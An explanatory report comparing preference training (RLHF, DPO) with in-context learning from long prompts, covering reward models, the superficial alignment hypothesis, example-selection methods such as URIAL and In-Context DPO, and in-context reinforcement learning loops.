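# Learning human preferences from the prompt: can long contexts replace training on human feedback?

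## Two ways to give a model human preferences

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. After its first training, it imitates text from the internet, including plenty that nobody wants from an assistant, so developers take further steps to fit its answers to what people prefer. The established method is to train the model on human judgments, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. This change persists whatever text the model is given later. Alternatively, developers can leave the weights alone and put examples of what people like in the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. This method has become more competitive now that models can process very long texts at once, and researchers have begun to ask how much of the training a long prompt could replace.

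### From predicting text to answering questions

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To write an answer, a model repeatedly picks a token according to its probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore has a probability distribution over all possible answers to a question, and both training and prompting change that distribution.

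The context window is the amount of text a model can read at once, measured in tokens. Instructions, examples and the question all have to fit inside it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, according to the Artificial Analysis page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer "Paris" instead. Developers train it further on example questions with good answers, using the same prediction objective but scoring only its predictions of the answer's tokens. The examples also teach a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from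 the model's and from the system prompt, a block of standing instructions at the top. Instruction tuning doesn't use preference labels, which record which of two answers is better.

In-context learning changes a model's behaviour through examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed, so the change disappears when the examples are removed. Lambert dates its wide use to around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. It can work even on base models with only a few examples. In this report, in-context preference learning means in-context learning from examples that show what people prefer.

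### Turning comparisons into scores

Preferences are usually collected as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. A person can supply the labels, but Lambert reports that in most popular datasets for training directly on pairs, a strong language model does.

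The standard way to get numbers out of these labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards, through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88 and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward for the same prompt.

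*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, reports that its labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same gap, that gap would be roughly 1.6 under the Bradley-Terry model. Each labeler would then pick the favoured answer 84% of the time, and two labelers would agree in 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of cases. Real pairs vary, but the figure gives a rough idea of how noisy the signal is.

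Bradley-Terry treats disagreement among annotators as noise around one shared score. If half of the annotators always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, the fitted model gives short and long answers the same score, even though no annotator is indifferent. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, doubts that a single correct reward exists, given how often annotators disagree among themselves and with the researchers who hired them.

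### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human comparisons. The InstructGPT recipe has three steps.

1. **Instruction tuning.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. This dataset held about 13,000 training prompts.
2. **Reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives an answer a number meant to predict human preference. It is a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single score. The training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the label. If the model scores the preferred answer 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point behind, the loss is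 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the right order.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with high scores become more likely. A penalty grows as the model moves away from the instruction-tuned version it started from.

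Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with a few examples to help it follow instructions. Two authors had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the reward model selected the best one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the prompt roughly halved the gap between the two models, from about 1.7 to 0.9 in log-odds. This is useful evidence about human preference, but it comes from a short prompt on a base model that is now very old.

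Current recipes have more stages, and in the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes preference training as one of several. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers uses a growing share of the computing, and some developers train specialist models and then merge their skills into a single model.

### Where the training leads

The penalty in the third step does more than keep the training stable. Without it, as Korbak points out, the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, and this would be so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason, which is that the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to the ones it has seen. The full objective is therefore

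expected reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving. For a question x and an answer y, the distribution that maximizes it is

new(y | x) = old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). This formula gives the maximum because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and the formula's right-hand side. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when they are equal.

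Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards 1 and 0, and let β be 0.5. The unnormalized weights are 0.5 × exp(2), about 3.69, and 0.5 × exp(0), which is 0.5. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Always giving the better answer would raise the expected reward from 0.88 to 1, but it would also raise the penalty from 0.16 to 0.35, so the reward minus the penalty would fall from 0.72 to 0.65. The result also depends on the starting model. If the better answer had started at 10%, it would have ended at only 45%, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

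Direct preference optimization, or DPO, runs the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β log(new(y | x) / old(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too many to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair and so cancels out of the reward gap. In the example, the gap is 0.5 × [log(0.88/0.5) − log(0.12/0.5)], or about 1. The Bradley-Terry probability of a label then depends only on the probabilities that the language model in training and its starting version assign to the two answers, so developers can train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model has the order wrong. Lambert adds that in practice both probabilities often fall, and the rejected answer's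 falls further.

### What a prompt has to do to replace training

Korbak reads the reward formula as Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained model is what results from updating one on the other. Prompting is conditioning too, "by definition" in Korbak's words, since a model's output always depends on the text before it. With both routes in the same terms, "replace" can have a fairly exact meaning. A prompt c is a substitute for training if, on new questions x,

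old(y | c, x) ≈ old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In the example above, the original model should give the better answer about 88% of the time when given the prompt, on questions that are not in the prompt.

That is a demanding standard. A prompt that raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to 60% moves it in the right direction, but not far enough. A prompt that works only on questions close to its examples also fails if the reward covers other questions too. Less obviously, the formula multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the odds between them should not change. For example, if people don't care whether a reply uses bullet points, a prompt whose examples happen to use them should not make them more common.

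Prompts also have less to match than the formula suggests, because real training falls short of it too. Korbak claims the equivalence only "in the limit", and reward models predict human preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. A prompt could therefore fall well short of the ideal distribution and still match an actual trained model. Researchers seldom measure the distribution. They usually count how often a judge prefers one model's answers, or how often the answers are correct. From a win rate alone, they cannot tell whether a model has learned a preference or a habit of style that the judge happens to like.

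### What goes into the prompt, and for which job

Feedback in a prompt can take three forms, each with a counterpart in RLHF. The first is example answers worth imitating, which are also used in instruction tuning. They show what is good but not what is bad. The second is preference pairs, which are also used to train reward models and in DPO. Only the label shows which answer is preferred, so a model that ignores it has just read two sample answers, one worse than the other. The third is scored attempts, which are the model's own earlier answers with a reward beside each, much as in the reinforcement learning step.

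Even a million-token context window holds only about 1,400 preference pairs, at a guess of 700 tokens each. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts gave about 200,000 pairs, assuming the minimum of four ranked answers per prompt. Replacing a dataset that size with a prompt would require selecting from it or compressing it.

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) compresses preference pairs into written rules. One language model reads 20 pairs and proposes rules that explain why the chosen answers won. The system merges duplicates, checks the rules on other pairs and writes those that pass into a system prompt, which an unchanged model then uses to answer questions. The paper compares this method with DPO on about 1,000 pairs, across seven datasets that mostly cover technical or specialized subjects such as code, mathematics and therapy. With another language model, GLM-5.1, as judge,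 the prompted answers won 69% of the time on average. The result for general helpfulness is much less reliable, since the prompted answers won 58% of comparisons with GLM-5.1 as judge but 29% with a Gemma model. Krishnan and colleagues concede that preferences spread over many kinds of request are hard to compress into a few rules.

A preference prompt can help a model write answers or judge them. To judge, the model reads two answers and predicts which one people would choose. Krishnan and colleagues also tested their rules this way. A judge that counted how many rules each answer satisfied picked the preferred answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 77% for the same judge without the rules. Accuracy rose on three datasets and fell on two. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses disagreement among labelers. Its model receives labeled pairs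 from one type of person, encoded as numerical features, plus a new unlabeled pair, and predicts which answer that type of person would choose. It could make separate predictions for a group that likes short answers and a group that likes long ones, whereas a single shared reward would average out their differences.

A prompted judge can replace the reward model in training. It can also improve answers without any training, by having the model redraft any answer the judge rejects as poor. But success at judging does not show that the examples in the judge's prompt would make the model write better answers unaided, so judging and writing need separate evidence. Lambert reports that language models used as judges tend to do worse than existing reward models on judging benchmarks.

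## The case for the prompt: a few examples are enough

A base model learns from text that includes patient explanations, careful advice and polite refusals, so it can already write like a good assistant some of the time. The strongest argument for prompting is that preference training mainly makes such answers more common, and that a few examples in the prompt can do the same. This is consistent with the RLHF formula, which only reweights the starting model's answers. But an answer that is possible in theory can still be too rare for any prompt to bring out, so the argument depends on experiments.

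### Anthropic's 14 conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early experiment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed 14 invented conversations between a person and an AI assistant before the user's question. Two of the authors wrote the conversations, which total 4,600 words, without tuning them to any test. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate. The experiment used base models of various sizes, the largest with 52 billion weights.

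The team also wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which one a model favoured. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models tended to do better with it. Scores rose even on the harmlessness questions, although none of the conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. The examples apparently conveyed a general character as well as replies to copy. The prompt's effect on other abilities depended on model size. Small models wrote worse code with the prompt, while the two largest wrote better code.

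At about 1.3 tokens per word, the conversations filled nearly three quarters of the models' 8,192-token context window. To free this space, Askell and colleagues moved the prompt's effect into the weights by a method called context distillation. The original model reads the prompt C followed by some ordinary text X, and its predictions for the tokens of X become targets. A copy of the model reads X without the prompt, and training adjusts the copy's weights to bring its predictions closer to the targets. The loss is

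KL(original(X | C), copy(X))

Training on the text of the prompt would have a different effect. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. The prompted model predicts 64 next, and a distilled copy should too. A model trained on the list predicts more lists like it, but the training doesn't teach it to begin with 64.

Contractors who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little. This shows that training can reproduce the effect of a prompt, but the case for the prompt depends on a prompt being able to reproduce the effect of training.

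### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and that alignment (instruction tuning and RLHF) then teaches it only which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If they are right, a small set of examples should be enough to align it.

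To test this, they collected 1,000 requests with good answers, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used them to instruction-tune a base model with 65 billion weights. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The workers rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

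This is evidence about human preference, but it comes from a model whose weights had changed. It shows that a small amount of data can have a large effect, but not whether the same data would work in a prompt. The 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens, which was too long for that model's prompt in 2023 but would fit in a million-token window now.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis token by token. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, answer 1,000 questions by always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base version of Llama 2 the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside its top three were mostly words of style or caution,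 such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The two models usually agreed on tokens that conveyed facts, and their predictions grew more alike as an answer went on.

These percentages understate the difference, because at every step the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. The remaining 7.8% is also about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer, and a single "cannot" can turn compliance into a refusal. The result is still encouraging for prompting, because it suggests that a base model needs the most help at the start of an answer, where examples can supply a pattern.

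### Choosing and styling the examples

For every question, Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, looked up new examples in a pool of 9,716 user requests, each with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A retriever, which compares texts by meaning, found the requests most similar to the question. Han's system copied them and their answers into the prompt until it had used about 3,000 tokens, enough for nine examples on average. It put the most similar example last, next to the question. A base model then continued the text with an answer.

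Adding retrieved examples to the prompt raised Llama 2 13B's win rate against DaVinci003 from 11.4% to 78.4%, as judged by GPT-4. Random examples from the same pool gave 62.9%, so most of the gain came from having good examples of any kind, and the rest from having relevant ones. The prompted model did about as well as Guanaco (76.9%), a model of the same size fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples, but worse than the RLHF-trained Llama-2-chat (84.1%). It was also inconsistent. For example, when asked for a brutal insult with swearing, it sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Han suspects this happened because some of the examples retrieved for this request contained refusals and others contained ordinary answers.

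Lin and colleagues used the same three examples for every question and concentrated on their style. In their method, URIAL, the examples answer questions about renewable energy, about getting a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights, and about torturing a friend who stole money. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style. Where a list suits the question, the answer opens in a friendly way, works through numbered points and closes with a short summary. The answer to the torture question is a refusal that expresses sympathy and suggests other things to do. A set of rules adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt comes before the examples and calls for helpful, polite, honest and harmless answers. The whole prompt takes 1,011 tokens. Because it never changes, a computer can process it once and reuse the result.

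OpenAI models scored answers to a mixed set of 1,000 requests on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 3.18 with plainly written examples, 3.72 with retrieved examples and 4.33 with URIAL. More than half of URIAL's lead over retrieval came from safety (4.29 against 2.17), which is unsurprising because the rules and the torture example address safety directly. The gap in helpfulness was much smaller (4.22 against 3.98). With URIAL, the two stronger base models in the study also outscored their tuned versions, though Lin and colleagues still recommend training for coding, mathematics and agents. A longer prompt wasn't clearly better, since eight examples made Llama 2 7B safer but lowered its other five scores.

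*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) varied the chat format, system prompt and examples in such prompts, and found that the examples mattered most. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) found that a model can sometimes do without the examples for part of its answer. This fits the finding that the gap between base and tuned models narrows as an answer goes on.

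### Adding rejected answers

A good answer on its own doesn't show which of its features people liked, so Gao and Das (2024) paired good answers with worse ones in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*. They took questions from a cooking site and a Reddit forum, and for each question labeled the answer with the most votes as preferred and the one with the fewest as less preferred. The model reads a few of these pairs and describes what sets the preferred answers apart. It then writes a preferred answer to a new question, with the pairs and its description still in the prompt.

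On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT with two ordinary examples beat ChatGPT with none in about 64% of cases. With contrastive examples and the description, it won in 76%. The gain on the cooking questions was small. All the scoring was automatic, and votes measure popularity, which also depends on things like posting time.

When Gao and Das replaced the low-rated human answers with answers the model had written without examples, the method worked as well and sometimes better. The contrast between good and bad answers may therefore help mostly by steering the model away from what it writes by default. If so, the prompt needs to show those default answers, and needs much less information about what people dislike.

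### Ranking answers with In-Context DPO

Examples can also help to choose between finished answers. DPO's implied reward for an answer is β log(new/old), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO*, let a model with demonstrations d in its prompt play the part of the new model, and the same model without them the part of the old one. The score of answer y to question x is then

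S(y) = log model(y | d, x) − log model(y | x)

The method, In-Context DPO, has four steps.

1. Put two demonstrations in the prompt, chosen at random or by similarity to the question.
2. Sample three answers with the demonstrations in place.
3. Compute each answer's log-probability with the demonstrations and without them.
4. Return the answer whose log-probability the demonstrations raised most.

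Suppose the model might give these three answers, with the remaining probability spread over others:

| Answer | Probability without demonstrations | Probability with demonstrations | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Helpful | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Rude | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.92 |

The vague answer is the most probable one even with the demonstrations, but the helpful answer has the highest S because its probability has quadrupled. Multiplying S by β gives DPO's implied reward, up to the shared term. If β is 0.5, the helpful answer's reward is higher than the vague one's by 0.5 × (1.39 − 0.18), or about 0.60. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would prefer the helpful answer to the vague one about 65% of the time.

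However, the algebra doesn't show that S measures human preference. Any shift in a model's probabilities is the ideal outcome of training on some reward, and S recovers that reward, whatever it is. If the demonstrations happen to rhyme, S may reward rhyme. Song and colleagues therefore checked S against GPT-4's rankings. S matched the rankings better than the answers' probabilities given the demonstrations did, but a separately trained reward model matched them best in most cases.

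They also used a reward model to score the quality of the chosen answers on conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama 2 7B scored −31 without demonstrations and 57 with demonstrations written by Llama-2-chat. Using S, the DPO-style score, to choose among three answers raised this to 62. Llama-2-chat itself scored 84. Nearly all the improvement came from the demonstrations.

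With further refinements, the prompt-based method reached 70, against 68 for actual DPO training. When GPT-3.5 supplied the good answers instead, DPO reached 95 and the prompt-based method only 63. A later version, *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method as competitive with DPO. The earlier figures support that description for the original source of good answers, but not for GPT-3.5.

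### How closely a prompt can copy a tuned model

A prompted base model can score highly without writing the same answers as a tuned one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared answers from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion weights. They measured similarity by reducing each answer to a set of word stems and dividing the number of stems two answers share by the number that appear in either. For each question, they sampled five answers from the prompted base model and kept the one closest to the tuned model's answer.

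The answers became more similar to the tuned model's as the prompts included more information about how that model answers. Example answers from the tuned model worked better than human-written ones, and examples on similar questions helped further. The best prompts also included a summary of the tuned model's answer to the question being asked. With these prompts, Llama 2 reached a similarity of 0.33 on open-ended questions, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers from the tuned model. On controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

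That is good evidence that a base model can write such answers, but weaker evidence that prompting can replace training, because the summaries require a tuned model to summarize. The comparison also uses the closest of five attempts on one side and an average on the other.

Lake and colleagues also found that a single answer from the tuned model often combined points that the base model made only across several attempts. The base model's points that the tuned model left out were usually unhelpful. Both findings fit the hypothesis. On these questions, training seems to have filtered and combined the base model's answers and suppressed little of value.

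### The hypothesis since 2024

The main challenge to this view comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on increasingly large sets of examples. About 100 examples fixed most formatting errors in mathematics and multi-step questions, but reasoning errors kept falling as the sets grew. They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On a school mathematics test, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers, it preferred the first model's 84.4% of the time.

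That judgment is a problem for the case for the prompt, because Han's win rates and most of URIAL's scores also come from a GPT judge. Such a judge can give an assistant high scores for its manner even when its answers are wrong. This matters less for responses such as advice or polite refusals, where manner is most of what people want.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model could gain by adjusting only its last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. These changes were enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but they fell short on tasks that depend more on knowledge.

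In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert agrees with the hypothesis that later training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model. But he rejects the word "superficial" because the results can be dramatic. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can improve a model more than millions of worked examples. On this view, even if the ability may come from pretraining, a short prompt might fail to bring it out.

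In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the argument by defining a task's complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it when the program can use the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, a small training set or some extra weights, so these can all be compared. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. A task that takes far more data to reach its very best score no longer counts against the hypothesis.

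By this measure, adapting a model can take very little information. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on the school mathematics test, while no base model in the study scored above 29.6% unaided. The best scores on an instruction-following test took a little over 10 million bits. Prompts gave modest gains at the shortest lengths, small training sets did better at medium lengths, and extra weights did best at the longest. The prompts held only a few examples, though, so the comparison doesn't show what a very long prompt could do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also set no limit on how long a "short" program can be, which makes the hypothesis easier to measure but harder to refute.

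The underlying idea is still current at Anthropic. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the 14 conversations from 2021 worked by eliciting a character that the model could already play. Training may do more than this, since it also refines the character.

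### Are these prompts only imitating RLHF?

Most of these prompts show good answers but no comparisons. A tuned model often wrote the answers. Han's experiments used answers from GPT-3.5, and In-Context DPO got its best results with answers from Llama-2-chat or GPT-3.5. Even URIAL's restyled answers follow ChatGPT's style. It seems fair to object that people's preferences had already shaped these answers through RLHF, and that the prompts only copied the results of that training.

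Where the examples came from may not matter to someone who only wants a good assistant. Not every method takes its examples from a tuned model, either. Two people wrote Anthropic's conversations, and people also wrote most of LIMA's training answers.

The objection is largely right, though, as a claim about learning from preferences. When Song and colleagues used the answers that people had chosen in HH-RLHF as demonstrations, Llama 2 scored −16. It scored 62 when they used Llama-2-chat's answers instead. They also tried a version of S that compares a prompt of chosen answers with a prompt of rejected ones. With the human-labeled data, this raised the score from −16 to −11, a gain of only 5 points, compared with 78 from better answers. Even then, neither prompt contained preference labels, because the program sorted the answers into the two prompts and did the comparison.

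Contrastive prompts address the objection more directly because the model reads both answers and the label. The written rules that Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka derived from labeled pairs also address it more directly. But a model given a contrastive prompt might just copy the better-looking answer, and only tests with shuffled answers can rule this out.

Imitation may also miss something that comparisons provide. Askell and colleagues trained some models on good examples alone and others on ranked pairs. The models trained on pairs were much better at picking the better answer when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but there was little difference when answers were simply right or wrong. Human preference is usually a matter of degree, so it resembles the tasks where good examples alone did worse.

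## The case for the prompt: models can learn from rewards they read

The most effective examples often came from a model that had already been through RLHF. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples, because the model learns from its own attempts and the rewards they receive. In-context reinforcement learning puts those attempts and rewards in the prompt instead of using them to update the weights. If this works, a prompt could do more than copy the results of another model's training.

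### Networks that learn while their weights stay fixed

The idea is older than chatbots. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) traces it to experiments from 2016. In one, Duan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Networks trained with their method, RL², kept improving at new tasks after training ended, using only their memory of what had happened so far.

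In 2023, Laskin and colleagues took a more direct approach, called algorithm distillation. They recorded the whole learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning programs, from unskilled early attempts to skilled later ones, and trained a network to predict each next action from everything before it. Since the histories show a learner improving, a network that continues them well has to improve too. One test used bandit problems, in which a player must find out which of several options gives the highest reward. The best options in the test were the opposite of those in training, but the network's choices still improved with experience, so it can't have just memorized the answers. Wang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the network was trained to imitate a learning algorithm. They find RL² more puzzling, because its training only rewarded good actions.

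Their proof concerns a narrower problem, which is to predict how much reward will follow from a given state. A standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate V for each state s using the estimate for the next state s′:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

R is the reward received on leaving s, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α scales the correction. Suppose a game moves from A to B with no reward and then ends with a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1, and start both estimates at 0. The first pass sets V(B) to 1 but leaves V(A) at 0, because the update to V(A) uses the old estimate for B. The second pass raises V(A) to 0.9, which is correct.

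Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process their input through a stack of layers. Earlier work had proved that, with certain weights, each layer of a simplified transformer makes exactly one such pass over the experience in its prompt. Wang and colleagues proved that this network's error approaches zero as the number of layers grows, and that its weights are among those that minimize the training loss. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), Xie, Chandra and colleagues proved that one layer is enough if the model writes down its intermediate estimates and reads them back. Each written step adds one pass. The error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor that depends on how much experience the prompt contains, so longer reasoning can't make up for too little experience.

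These proofs show that a fixed network can do a form of reinforcement learning as it reads, but not that any commercial language model does. The networks lack softmax, a nonlinear step in ordinary attention, and their input is neatly arranged numbers instead of text. They predict rewards but never choose actions. Training to minimize the loss is not guaranteed to find these weights, although small experiments by both teams support the theory.

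### A loop of attempts and rewards

In early tests on bandit problems, language models often needed special help and still did worse than standard algorithms, according to *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025). This team, which is not the one behind In-Context DPO, turned to tasks that suit language models better. Its method repeats five steps for each problem.

1. Build a prompt from the stored attempts with their rewards, the task description and a short instruction.
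2. Have the model write a new attempt.
3. Score the attempt, either as a whole or step by step.
4. Store the attempt with its scores, each after the word "Reward".
5. Return to step 1.

The instruction asks the model either to explore, by giving a response completely different from all the earlier ones, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. One version of the method alternates between the two, while another lets the model choose. The model's only feedback is the numerical rewards.

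In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the attempts and scored them, giving each step 3 points if 24 was surely still reachable, 1 if it was likely reachable and 0 if it was impossible. One attempt in the paper's sample prompt uses the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The first step adds 9 and 10 to get 19, and the second subtracts 13 to get 6. The third adds the remaining 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them. The steps receive rewards of 3, 3 and 0, which show where the attempt went wrong.

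Song and colleagues compared the loop with three other ways to use repeated attempts. Best-of-N samples attempts independently and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own answer in words and revises it. In Reflexion, it writes a reflection on each attempt and reads the reflections before the next. These are the results for the alternating version of the loop:

| Task | Source of the reward | Reward loop | Best-of-N | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
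|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, problems solved | GPT-4.1 itself | 90% | 49% | 47% | 44% |
| ScienceWorld, points out of 100 | The game | 88 | 75 | 83 | 74 |
| Unseen abstracts, overlap with the original | The original abstract | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The 90% figure measures how often the method finds a solution at all, counting a problem as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right, even if the last one was wrong. The comparison with Best-of-N is fair, because the team used the true answer check to choose that method's best attempt. But independent samples can repeat the same mistake 50 times, while in the loop the model sees its old attempts and is regularly told to try something different, which alone could explain part of the gap. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that false rewards hardly changed the improvement in a similar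 loop, a result discussed below with other tests of labels.

ScienceWorld is a text game with 30 science tasks, such as changing the state of water. GPT-4.1 mini chose the actions, and the game itself awarded points for reaching subgoals. The scores again come from the best attempt so far. Self-Refine came fairly close here.

Creative writing is the task nearest to human preference. The model had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a given, unrelated sentence. GPT-4.1 scored each passage for coherence from 1 to 10 against a fixed reference text. After 50 rounds, an automatic judge that tends to agree with human ratings chose the loop's passage over Reflexion's 59% of the time, over Self-Refine's 86% and over best-of-N's 94%. Over another 50 rounds, the loop's coherence scores kept rising, while Self-Refine's levelled off and then fell. The loop did not beat Self-Refine with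 every model. With Phi-4, a smaller open model, Self-Refine won 52% of comparisons with the loop. Self-Refine also did slightly better on one mathematics competition when the model Qwen3-32B reasoned at length (83% against 80%).

GPT-4.1 gave itself the rewards in the Game of 24 and in creative writing. Song and colleagues justify this by the common belief that judging an answer is easier than producing one, though they expect self-given rewards to limit improvement more than outside ones. Self-given rewards have a more basic limitation for learning preferences, because a model's score for its own essay contains no new information about what readers want. The score can only help the model act on preferences it already has from training.

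The test on abstracts does bring in new information. The team took 30 papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended and asked the model to write each abstract from the title alone. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the original abstract's wording appears in the attempt. Best-of-N reached 0.44 with 1,024 samples, while the loop reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. This is good evidence that the model learned something new from the rewards. But recall doesn't penalize extra words, so a model could also raise its score by writing longer abstracts and keeping whatever helped.

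When nobody can supply a score, a model's attempts can be scored against its own most common answer. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) looks up unlabeled questions similar to the target question and has the model answer each one eight times. It treats the most common answer as correct, and each attempt receives praise or correction depending on whether it matches. The model comments on its attempts, and the whole record goes into the prompt for the target question. On AMC, a school mathematics competition, this raised the score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 34.8% to 55.3%. But performance tended to decline in the later rounds, and another model, Qwen3-8B, sometimes fell below its starting score. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to noisy and contradictory attempts accumulating in the prompt. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, so it is poorly suited to essays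 or advice.

Song and colleagues' loop is also limited as a substitute for RLHF because it starts every problem with an empty store. RLHF changes a model's answers even to questions that nobody has scored. A prompt can do this only if it contains something that applies to problems other than the one it came from.

### Turning attempts into written lessons

Written lessons can apply more widely than scored attempts, and they are much shorter, so more experience fits in the context window. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that Shinn and colleagues called Reflexion, their early method of this kind, "verbal reinforcement learning" in 2023. A written lesson can explain a failure, which a score can't, but the explanation may be wrong. Repeated refinement can keep a model stuck on its first guess, and Song and colleagues warn that invented feedback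 can build up over successive rounds.

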